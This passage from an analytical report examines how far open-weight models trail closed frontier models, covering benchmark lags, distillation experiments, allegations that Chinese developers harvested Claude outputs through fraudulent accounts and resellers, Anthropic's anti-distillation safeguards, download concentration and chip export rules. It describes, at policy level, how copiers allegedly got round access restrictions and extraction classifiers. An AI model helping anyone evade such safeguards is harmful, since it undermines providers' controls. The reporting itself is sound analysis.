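| Artificial Analysis index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
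| Several hacking benchmarks combined (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Benchmarks in all subjects combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long computer tasks (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated company network (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

Z.AI's own, more favorable estimate placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, which would mean a lag of two months at most. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but on a private coding test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

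Lags are also sensitive to small differences in score, because they jump from one closed release to the next. On the index that Raschka used, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, counting from the release of OpenAI's o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 scored 12 points below o1 on their tests and that an updated version closed the gap only in May 2025, so they put the catch-up time at 8.5 months. Both estimates are reasonable, although the second is about twice the first.

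### Why private tests show longer lags

In the spring of 2026, open models trailed closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones, whose questions only the testers have. These figures come from setting a series of score levels on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measuring the time between when a closed model first passed each level and when an open model did. The 17 benchmarks gave about 110 usable results.

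Contamination is the simplest explanation. Developers train models on web data, which can include public benchmark questions and their answers. If they don't filter this material out, a model can recall an answer it could not have worked out, even if no one intended to cheat.

A developer can also tune a model to a public test by building thousands of similar practice tasks. The model improves at that kind of task, but the score then overstates its ability at everything else. Cloutier and colleagues consider this easy with public benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open developers do it more aggressively than closed ones. Distillation might have a similar effect if the copied answers are mostly for familiar kinds of task.

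CAISI's results fit this account. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software faults, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81, a gap of 6 points. The gap was 36 points on PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating working programs into another programming language, where GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

But the choice of tests can widen a gap even without contamination. PortBench is harder, and hard tests leave more room for models to differ. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. A test on which both models get nearly everything right cannot show a 36-point gap. Private benchmarks also cover different subjects from public ones. All three reasoning benchmarks among the 17 were private, so a weakness in reasoning would look the same as a weakness on unseen questions.

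Some features of private testing probably make the lag look too long. To keep their questions secret, testers often rent Chinese models from other hosts instead of using the developers' own servers, and some hosts run open models with faults that lower their scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.AI's published results. OpenAI had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have helped its models pass certain levels early. The first model to pass a level has also often done so partly by luck, and testers tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky score.

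So the 8-to-10-month estimate may be somewhat too long, and the 4-to-6-month estimate is probably too short for anyone whose work doesn't resemble a public test. The private figure also predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and I know of no comparably broad private measurement since.

### Whether the lag is growing

Mozilla's fit to the METR data implies that open models are catching up quickly. Mozilla gives a doubling time for the time horizon of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones. In one month, open models therefore cover ground that took closed models 5.5/3.9, or 1.41, months. The lag changes each month by

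1 − (closed doubling time ÷ open doubling time) = 1 − 5.5/3.9 ≈ −0.4 months

At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months would disappear in about eleven months, and open models would then pull ahead. That is hard to believe, because closed developers can study and run every open model. One strong new model can change a trend fitted to a short series of models a lot, so this trend is better evidence that the lag was falling over the period than that it will keep falling.

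Several other series also show a decline. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. The Artificial Analysis series fell from its peak of 9.8 months to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the catch-up time halves with each new period of AI development. But their claim rests on three periods, and the latest halving, from 8.5 months to 4.8, depends on treating Opus 4.5 as the model to catch. The catch-up time was six months for GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their tests and came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5.

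Across the 17 benchmarks, both public and private, open models' lag behind closed ones was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards. Raschka's release-day figures show no obvious trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

Estimates of the lag disagree partly because they start at different dates. DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024, when open models had fallen far behind on the Artificial Analysis index, and R1 followed less than a month later. A series that starts with V3 will show a falling lag, while one that starts with R1 may well show a rising one. We should expect this if the lag moves in cycles, as Cloutier and colleagues think. In such a cycle, a closed lab finds a new method, such as training models to reason at length, and jumps ahead until the others work out what it did and catch up.

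The lag also depends on how fast the closed frontier improves, because a lag in months is roughly the gap in points divided by the points the closed frontier gains each month. On the ECI, the closed frontier rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. *The Epoch Brief* reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), a gain of a little over 2 points a month since April. These rates are approximate because Epoch recalculates old scores as new results come in. A constant gap of 8 points would be a lag of about seven months at the earlier rate and less than four at the later one.

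Open models can therefore get closer in time without getting any closer in ability, as in the 2^(L/d) calculation. Judging whether they are gaining on the leader means looking at the gap in points as well. Mozilla found a gap of five ECI points on 1 September 2026, smaller than the spring average of eight, but that was a single day's measurement soon after a run of strong open releases.

I think open models matched closed models' scores on public tests sooner in 2026 than in 2024, but that nobody has shown a steady trend since early 2025. The evidence that the lag has shrunk is weaker on private tests, except for AISI's cyber results.

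### Unreleased models, reliability, cost and power

These lags are counted from the day each closed model went on sale, so they exclude any time its developer had it privately before then. GPT-4, for example, finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of whether a model can do a whole job without supervision. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with one attempt at each and no human help, the open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. The best closed models did well on those but fell short on tasks that needed more judgment. Cloutier and colleagues ranked Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5 in their own tests but still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model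 and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

How far open models trail closed ones varies widely by task, and a single figure for the lag averages over these differences. In comparisons that Mozilla collected, mostly from vendors, Kimi K3 came first in building web pages and almost tied with a leading OpenAI model on command-line tasks, scoring 88.3 percent against 88.8. On professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, so graders would prefer its work about 63 percent of the time. The difference was larger still in finding several facts scattered through a very long document, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41.

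Open models are usually cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro $0.28 on narrow tasks that both models always solved. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so these figures are estimates of what a customer would pay. V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but a user could run it about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. When someone can easily check the answers and keep the best one, the lag may be much shorter if the models are compared at equal cost rather than at an equal number of attempts.

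A lag in months also doesn't show how much capability a user loses by choosing an open model. Mozilla interprets the METR results to mean that both open and closed models can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that neither can do tasks that take more than twelve. If so, a four-month lag matters only for tasks that take between eight and twelve hours, except where users are competing with each other.

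### American and Chinese open-weight leaders

Chinese developers have set nearly all the recent records for open models, so the lag usually reported for open models is in practice the lag for Chinese ones. On the 17 benchmarks, leaving out every open model from outside China made almost no difference to the lag after July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. American open models were much weaker for most of that time. In May 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then nine months old, had an ECI score of 141, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had 152.

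Raschka gives separate figures for 3 December 2026:

| Model | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed leader) | 368 | | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese open leader) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (American open leader) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

The two open leaders are 84 days apart on the closed models' timeline, since Anthropic reached Ergo's level in June and K3.1 Pro's in September. No American open model has matched K3.1 Pro yet, and the 84 days do not indicate how long that will take. American open models took at most about four months to pass Kimi K3. Closed models had reached K3's July score in April and reached Ergo's higher score in June.

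On this index, open-weight models were about three months behind the public frontier in early December for users free to choose any model, and about six months behind for a government agency or company that will not run Chinese models.

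## Experiments and allegations on copying frontier models by distillation

Most leading open-weight developers have far less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet their models stay within months of the public frontier. Copying is one explanation. American companies and government agencies accuse Chinese developers of training their models on huge numbers of answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini. If open models depend on such copying, closed developers have some control over the models meant to keep them in check.

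### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model (the teacher) into a weaker one (the student), a developer takes four steps:

1. The developer gathers prompts, such as mathematics problems or faulty programs.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's written reasoning if that is visible.
3. It filters the results, for example by checking final answers or running the code.
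4. It trains the student on what is left, adjusting the weights to make the teacher's text more probable.

A developer that holds the teacher's weights can also train on the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives 90 percent to "Canberra", 8 percent to "Sydney" and the rest to other tokens. If p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's, training minimises

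−Σ p(x) log q(x)

This is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's for every token. A closed model's customer sees only the text, usually "Canberra", and can only minimise −log q("Canberra"). Over many sampled answers the two quantities have the same average, so training on text has the same goal but is noisier and needs more examples. "Distillation" originally meant training on the probabilities, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out, but the disputes over copying closed models are about training on text.

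A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat what succeeded. If no program can check the answers, a stronger model can score them. The student then learns from its own attempts and could in principle find solutions that the teacher would not have written.

### Distillation experiments from 2023 to 2026

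*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an influential early study by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, found that open models of up to 13 billion weights trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but little of its knowledge. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the best imitator's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. On more targeted tests, however, the imitators barely improved except at tasks that the copied answers covered well. Starting from a stronger base model helped more than adding copied answers.

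Copying worked much better once students could learn from a teacher's reasoning. In the R1 paper (2025), DeepSeek trained smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family, on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. For comparison, it trained a Qwen model of 32 billion weights without a teacher, through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Other mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
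|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

Even the distilled 7B model beat the much larger reinforcement-learning model at competition mathematics. It did worse on science, probably because science questions depend more on stored knowledge. Epoch AI states in a note that the distilled models learned from R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on text. The result therefore applies more directly to closed models than the note implies. The main difference is that R1 shows its full reasoning, while closed models often hide theirs or show a summary.

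A student model may need very few examples. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen 32B model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 26.7 to 50 percent, above the 44.6 percent of OpenAI's o1-preview. Training on all 59,000 examples the team had collected raised it only to 53.3 percent. A thousand examples cannot contain much new mathematics, so they probably helped the model make better use of mathematics it had already learned. The model still scored well below o1-preview on graduate-level science.

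*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much a model gains from training on another model's reasoning as well as its answers. A Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 3.4 percent on school mathematics problems after training on questions and answers alone. With reasoning from small or mid-sized GPT, Claude and Gemini models, it scored between 52 and 55 percent. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, since the model scored below 1 percent before this training, while Meta reports about 78 percent for its own chat version of the same model. On the harder MATH problems, adding reasoning raised the score only from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent.

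Distillation can nearly close the gap with frontier models on a single task. *PassNet* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write code that makes neural networks run faster, kept 3,899 of the more successful attempts, and trained a Qwen model with 30 billion weights on them. The training raised the Qwen model's score from 0.139 to 0.371, closing 86 percent of the gap to the frontier models' score of 0.410.

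These results partly revise the 2023 conclusion. Student models can now learn methods as well as style, because they start from stronger base models and imitate worked reasoning. But the largest gains are still on the kinds of task that the copied examples cover.

### How much computing power distillation saves

Epoch AI asked whether distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, roughly what some Chinese developers face. Using models distilled from R1, it estimated that distillation reduces the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Epoch distrusts such large reductions because they depend so much on the benchmark.

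Broader comparisons show smaller savings. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models may have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts. Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it.

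A developer that distills a frontier model still has to do much of the work of building its own. It needs a base model large enough to learn from the teacher model's outputs, and a model that reasons well across many kinds of task usually also needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

### Allegations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the companies allegedly went through resellers.

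The numbers were much larger in September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers. It gave counts for five:

| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
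| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | no figure |
| Z.AI | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 |

According to Anthropic, the other two, SenseTime and MiniMax, got transcripts through the resale market. SenseTime allegedly bought them from data vendors, and MiniMax allegedly set up its own reselling service through a shell company.

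Not every exchange produces a training example. Anthropic believes that Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and that Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems. It also alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. If so, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service at that time may partly have been measuring Claude. Testers who ran the published weights themselves would not have been affected.

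In September, three U.S. agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six developers and called distillation the "critical core" of their work. The agencies based this claim on the campaigns' size and sophistication. But the volume of copying is a poor measure of its effect, as s1's small gain from 58,000 extra examples suggests.

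Some details of the advisory are also hard to reconcile with other dates and reports. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also write that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3, so its answers could have shaped only the last stages of training. Anthropic reported only one distillation attempt on Fable, by Z.AI.

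OpenAI has complained publicly about distillation since early 2025, and Google published a report on the practice in 2026. In 2025, before Anthropic's reports, DeepSeek denied part of the accusation. It told the referees who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature* that R1 had not learned from copied OpenAI reasoning, although its base model had trained on web pages that would have included AI-written text. That denial doesn't cover the later allegations about Claude.

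The companies making these accusations compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for keeping export controls on chips. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular developers with high confidence, based on network addresses, request data and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It has published counts and descriptions but not the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check most of its claims. Some people have looked for signs of distillation by comparing the words that different models overuse. The results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give them.

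### Anthropic's countermeasures

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning tokens that copiers extract. Anthropic restricts access to Claude's full reasoning, uses classifiers to block attempts to extract it, and raises the cost of repeated attempts. Xu's (许, 2026) *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

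Xu also reports an Anthropic experiment on how much a copier loses by training on summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4 percent of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8 percent. The difference is hard to interpret because the article gives no score for the student before distillation. If the student started at 70 percent, the summaries preserved only about a sixth of the gain, but if it started at 40 percent, they preserved almost four-fifths.

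A 99 percent cut could still leave a copier with plenty of data. One percent of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges is about 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. Matching a frontier model across many long tasks would probably require more and better examples than DeepSeek needed. The open models released so far are not a test of whether the measures work, because developers probably collected most of the training data before the measures were introduced. Moonshot, for example, began selling K3.1 Pro only eleven days after Anthropic's announcement.

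Defending against copiers also costs Anthropic money. Xu reports that the company said publicly it had turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, and that it urged other providers to build similar defences because copiers can otherwise move to a less protected model.

### Whether open models would fall far behind without distillation

No one has published the most direct test, which would be to train the same frontier-scale model twice, with and without a closed teacher's outputs. Epoch's estimates allow a rough calculation instead. Suppose that losing distillation tripled the computing power a follower needed. Since the amount needed for any given level of performance has been falling threefold a year, a follower with a fixed budget would reach each level a year later. If its computing power also grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with frontier spending, the delay would be

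log 3 ÷ log (3 × 2.5) ≈ 0.55 years

or about six and a half months. If the computing power needed rose fivefold, the delay would be nearly ten months. Added to a lag of about four months on general tests, that would put open models roughly 10 to 14 months behind, which would matter most in contests with the leader. The calculation is crude, partly because some of the threefold yearly improvement may itself come from distillation.

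Followers can also catch up without distillation. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning without any worked examples of reasoning, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to its performance within seven months, although DeepMind had published few details. Several labs likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

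Developers can also distill open-weight models, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say the models Moonshot distilled include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Closed developers also cannot take back transcripts that copiers have already saved. The evidence therefore suggests that distillation shortens open models' lag behind closed ones, perhaps by half or more, but not that open models would stop being competitive without it.

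### Why copiers need continued access

Distillation doesn't guarantee a short lag either. A copier can start only when it gains access to the teacher model, and then has to collect outputs and train on them. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run might take. The copier's true lag also includes any time the leader kept the model to itself before giving others access.

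Saved outputs also lose value as frontier models improve. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A copier that lost access would keep what its model had already learned but would have to work out the leader's next advance some other way. Cloutier and colleagues expect followers to do this eventually even without distillation, but sooner with it.

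So distillation helps followers more with capabilities that leaders sell widely than with those that one developer keeps to itself. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. A company seeking exclusive power from a capability would have good reason to restrict access in the same way.

Anthropic alleges that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.AI tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of Anthropic's safeguards, and turned to another American company's top model, using the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results. Anthropic does not name the other company, but the NSA, CISA and FBI report that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 scored just below GPT-5.5 and further below Mythos Preview. One would expect this ordering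 if GLM-5.3's skills were limited by those of the best model on sale, though differences this small could also be chance. Anthropic's restrictions may have kept Z.AI from learning Claude's best hacking skills, but they could not stop it from learning similar skills from a competitor's model.

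## Data on who produces open-weight base models

A developer that trains a model on a stronger model's answers still needs a base model to start from, and few organisations build good ones. Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish and download open-weight models, hosts more than 3 million models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers the leading language models by tracking only about 1,500. Most people who adapt a language model start from one of a few model families.

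### Derivative models and the base models beneath them

Derivatives of a base model include fine-tuned versions, adapters (small files of extra weights that change how the base model behaves) and quantised versions (which store each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine). Uploaders can name the base model in a tag, and researchers count derivatives from those tags.

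Among open-weight base models, Alibaba's Qwen family has the most derivatives. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 in its spring survey. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of Hugging Face's summer survey, gives 151,448, or 2.6 times Meta's total. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the autumn survey, gives more than 170,000 by the end of November.

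Many derivatives involve no new training. The summer survey found 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Lambert and Brand exclude such conversions and any derivative with five or fewer downloads. Even without these, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026.

A popular base model attracts improvements, which make it more popular. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes this feedback loop for Chinese models in general. But the loop hasn't kept earlier leaders ahead. The French company Mistral had 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023 and Meta had 44 percent in August 2024, but by February 2026 Meta was down to 11 percent. Developers can switch to a better base model, although they have to repeat their fine-tuning.

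Everyone who builds on a base model inherits its maker's decisions, such as which languages the model learned well and what it refuses to discuss. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that this matters more when many developers build on the same few models and the maker withholds the data and code. The maker may be in another country. According to The AI Wire, most American releases above 100 billion weights in 2026 were built on Chinese models.

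### Why download counts disagree

Estimates of China's share of downloads range from 17 to 56 percent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and drops models with fewer than 200 downloads. Its figures on recent use also exclude models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps downloading some old models that hardly anybody uses. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* attributes much higher national shares to the same study. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* supplies the American figure for the Hugging Face survey.

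| Estimate | What it covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | New models, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads from February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| The Decoder | Popular new models in 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Lambert and Brand | Leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |

Much of the difference comes from how copies of models are attributed. In the first row, individual users and international online groups account for 58 percent of downloads. The most downloaded account that year, with 16.4 percent, was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models. A DeepSeek model downloaded from that account did not count toward China's total. Lambert and Brand track models from named developers and assign each developer to the country where it is headquartered, so the online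 groups are excluded and every country's share grows. The Decoder's figures may come from the study's public dashboard, which uses less carefully filtered data.

*Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an analysis by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, credits each download to the maker of the original base model. On that count, Qwen had 51 percent of language-model downloads in September 2026, up from 29 percent a year earlier, and Meta had 4.6 percent. But 38 percent of Qwen's downloads were of copies on other people's accounts, so counting by uploader would have cut its share to about 32 percent.

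None of these counts measures how much a model is used. A download is a request for a file, and testing software can make thousands of requests without anyone using the model. A company that serves a million customers may need to download the weights only once.

The totals also provide little information about models near the frontier, because a ranking of developers by downloads mostly reflects who makes good small models. Models with under 1 billion weights account for 83 percent of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and those above 100 billion for 1 percent. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads (32.9 million) as all models from Z.AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

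### Measuring concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often summarise how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI is 1 if one producer has the whole market and 1/n if n producers have equal shares. It equals the probability that two downloads picked at random come from the same producer. Because the index squares each producer's share, a large number of tiny producers barely changes it. Regulators multiply the index by 10,000, and the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800, or 0.18, as highly concentrated.

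Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models with at least 250 billion weights, as of 23 May 2026. Adding up each developer's entries gives these shares:

| Developer | Downloads (millions) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 71.3 | 0.598 | 0.358 |
| Meta | 24.5 | 0.206 | 0.042 |
| Moonshot AI | 11.7 | 0.098 | 0.010 |
| Z.AI | 7.9 | 0.066 | 0.004 |
| Alibaba | 3.8 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
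| Total | 119.2 | 1.000 | 0.415 |

An HHI of 0.415 is equivalent to 2.4 producers of equal size (1 ÷ 0.415). All of Meta's downloads here are of Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Without it, the HHI rises to 0.59 and every remaining developer is Chinese. The list leaves out less popular large models, so the true HHI for this size class is probably somewhat lower.

When models of all sizes are counted, the leader is different but the concentration is similar. In February 2026, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, and eight other leading developers had 71.2 million between them. The HHI for the nine was between 0.48 and 0.57, depending on how the 71.2 million downloads were split among the eight. Alibaba released a new generation of Qwen that month, which inflated Qwen's share. In December 2025, the index was at least 0.37 by the same method.

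Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion downloads of models from China, 723 million from the United States and 163 million from Europe up to March 2026. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which measures concentration, was 0.45 across these regions, up from 0.39 a year earlier, when the United States led. Longpre and colleagues, whose data go back further, found that concentration peaked around 2021, when Google, Meta and OpenAI dominated. It fell after the image generator Stable Diffusion brought in thousands of hobbyists in 2022, and began to rise again in 2025.

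In an ordinary market, a high HHI suggests that the leader could raise prices, but Alibaba and DeepSeek cannot charge for weights users have already downloaded. The risk here is that the supply of new models stops, and the HHI by region may matter more for that risk than the HHI by company. If only DeepSeek stopped publishing, its users could switch to Kimi or GLM, but a decision in Beijing or Washington could affect all three at once.

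The index also doesn't measure how easily newcomers can enter. Xiaomi, better known for phones, released a model in December 2025 that by January accounted for 27.2 percent of the open-model traffic measured on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. A high HHI is less worrying when newcomers can enter this quickly, but few companies have Xiaomi's money.

### What it costs to stay near the frontier

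Engineers estimate that a training run takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 (2024) reports that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Each chip therefore did about 330 trillion useful operations a second. A developer whose chips or software ran at half that speed would have paid twice as much at the same rental price.

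According to DeepSeek's report, this sum excludes earlier research and experiments, which can cost far more than the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments. A developer also has to keep engineers who can run thousands of chips on one job for weeks and researchers who can tell which small experiments will still work at full scale. Developing the next model requires the same kinds of spending and staff again.

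The leading Chinese developers have paid for it in different ways:

- DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund, which financed it.
- Moonshot AI relied on outside investors. Alibaba's annual report for the year to March 2024 disclosed an investment of about $800 million for roughly 36 percent of the company.
- Z.AI listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised about HK$4.3 billion, or some $560 million.
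- Alibaba pays from its own shopping and cloud businesses. In February 2025 it pledged at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

Alibaba owns a stake in Moonshot, so two of the five developers in the HHI table are not fully independent of each other. The developers' resources are also unequal. Alibaba planned to spend more than 30 times as much in one year as Z.AI raised from its listing, though much of that spending was for serving cloud customers.

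Some Chinese developers have roughly a tenth of the computing power of their American rivals, by the Epoch AI comparison used earlier for distillation. For a tenfold disadvantage, the formula used there gives a delay of

log 10 ÷ log (3 × 2.5) ≈ 1.14 years

or about 14 months. The measured lags are shorter, even on private tests. Distillation and published research probably explain some of the difference. Followers may also put a larger part of their chips into training, which would fit with Moonshot's shortage of capacity for new subscribers.

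### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

American export controls restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

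Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That implies a current interval of about six months. If Moonshot were the only developer of leading open models, and each new model arrived 64 days behind the closed frontier, as K3.1 Pro did, the lag averaged over the time between releases would be about two months plus half the interval. Doubling the interval would raise that average from about five months to about eight.

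That calculation assumes that the slower releases would be just as close to the frontier when they came out, which is optimistic for a company with fewer chips. Other developers could fill the gaps between Moonshot's models, but its strongest open rivals are also Chinese and face the same rule. The forecast also describes a total loss of access, while the rule sets up a licensing system, so the effect depends heavily on how many licences Washington grants.

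Chinese chips could replace some of the lost capacity. Hugging Face notes that Chinese developers now release models that explicitly support domestic chips, and that Alibaba has invested in chips for inference. But running a finished model on a chip is easier than training a new one on it, and the lag stays short only if developers keep training new models. In the autumn survey of the most prominent models on Hugging Face, developers disclosed training on Nvidia hardware for 41.6 percent of the models and disclosed no training hardware for about half. Nvidia therefore accounts for around four-fifths of the models with a known chip.

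### Producers outside China

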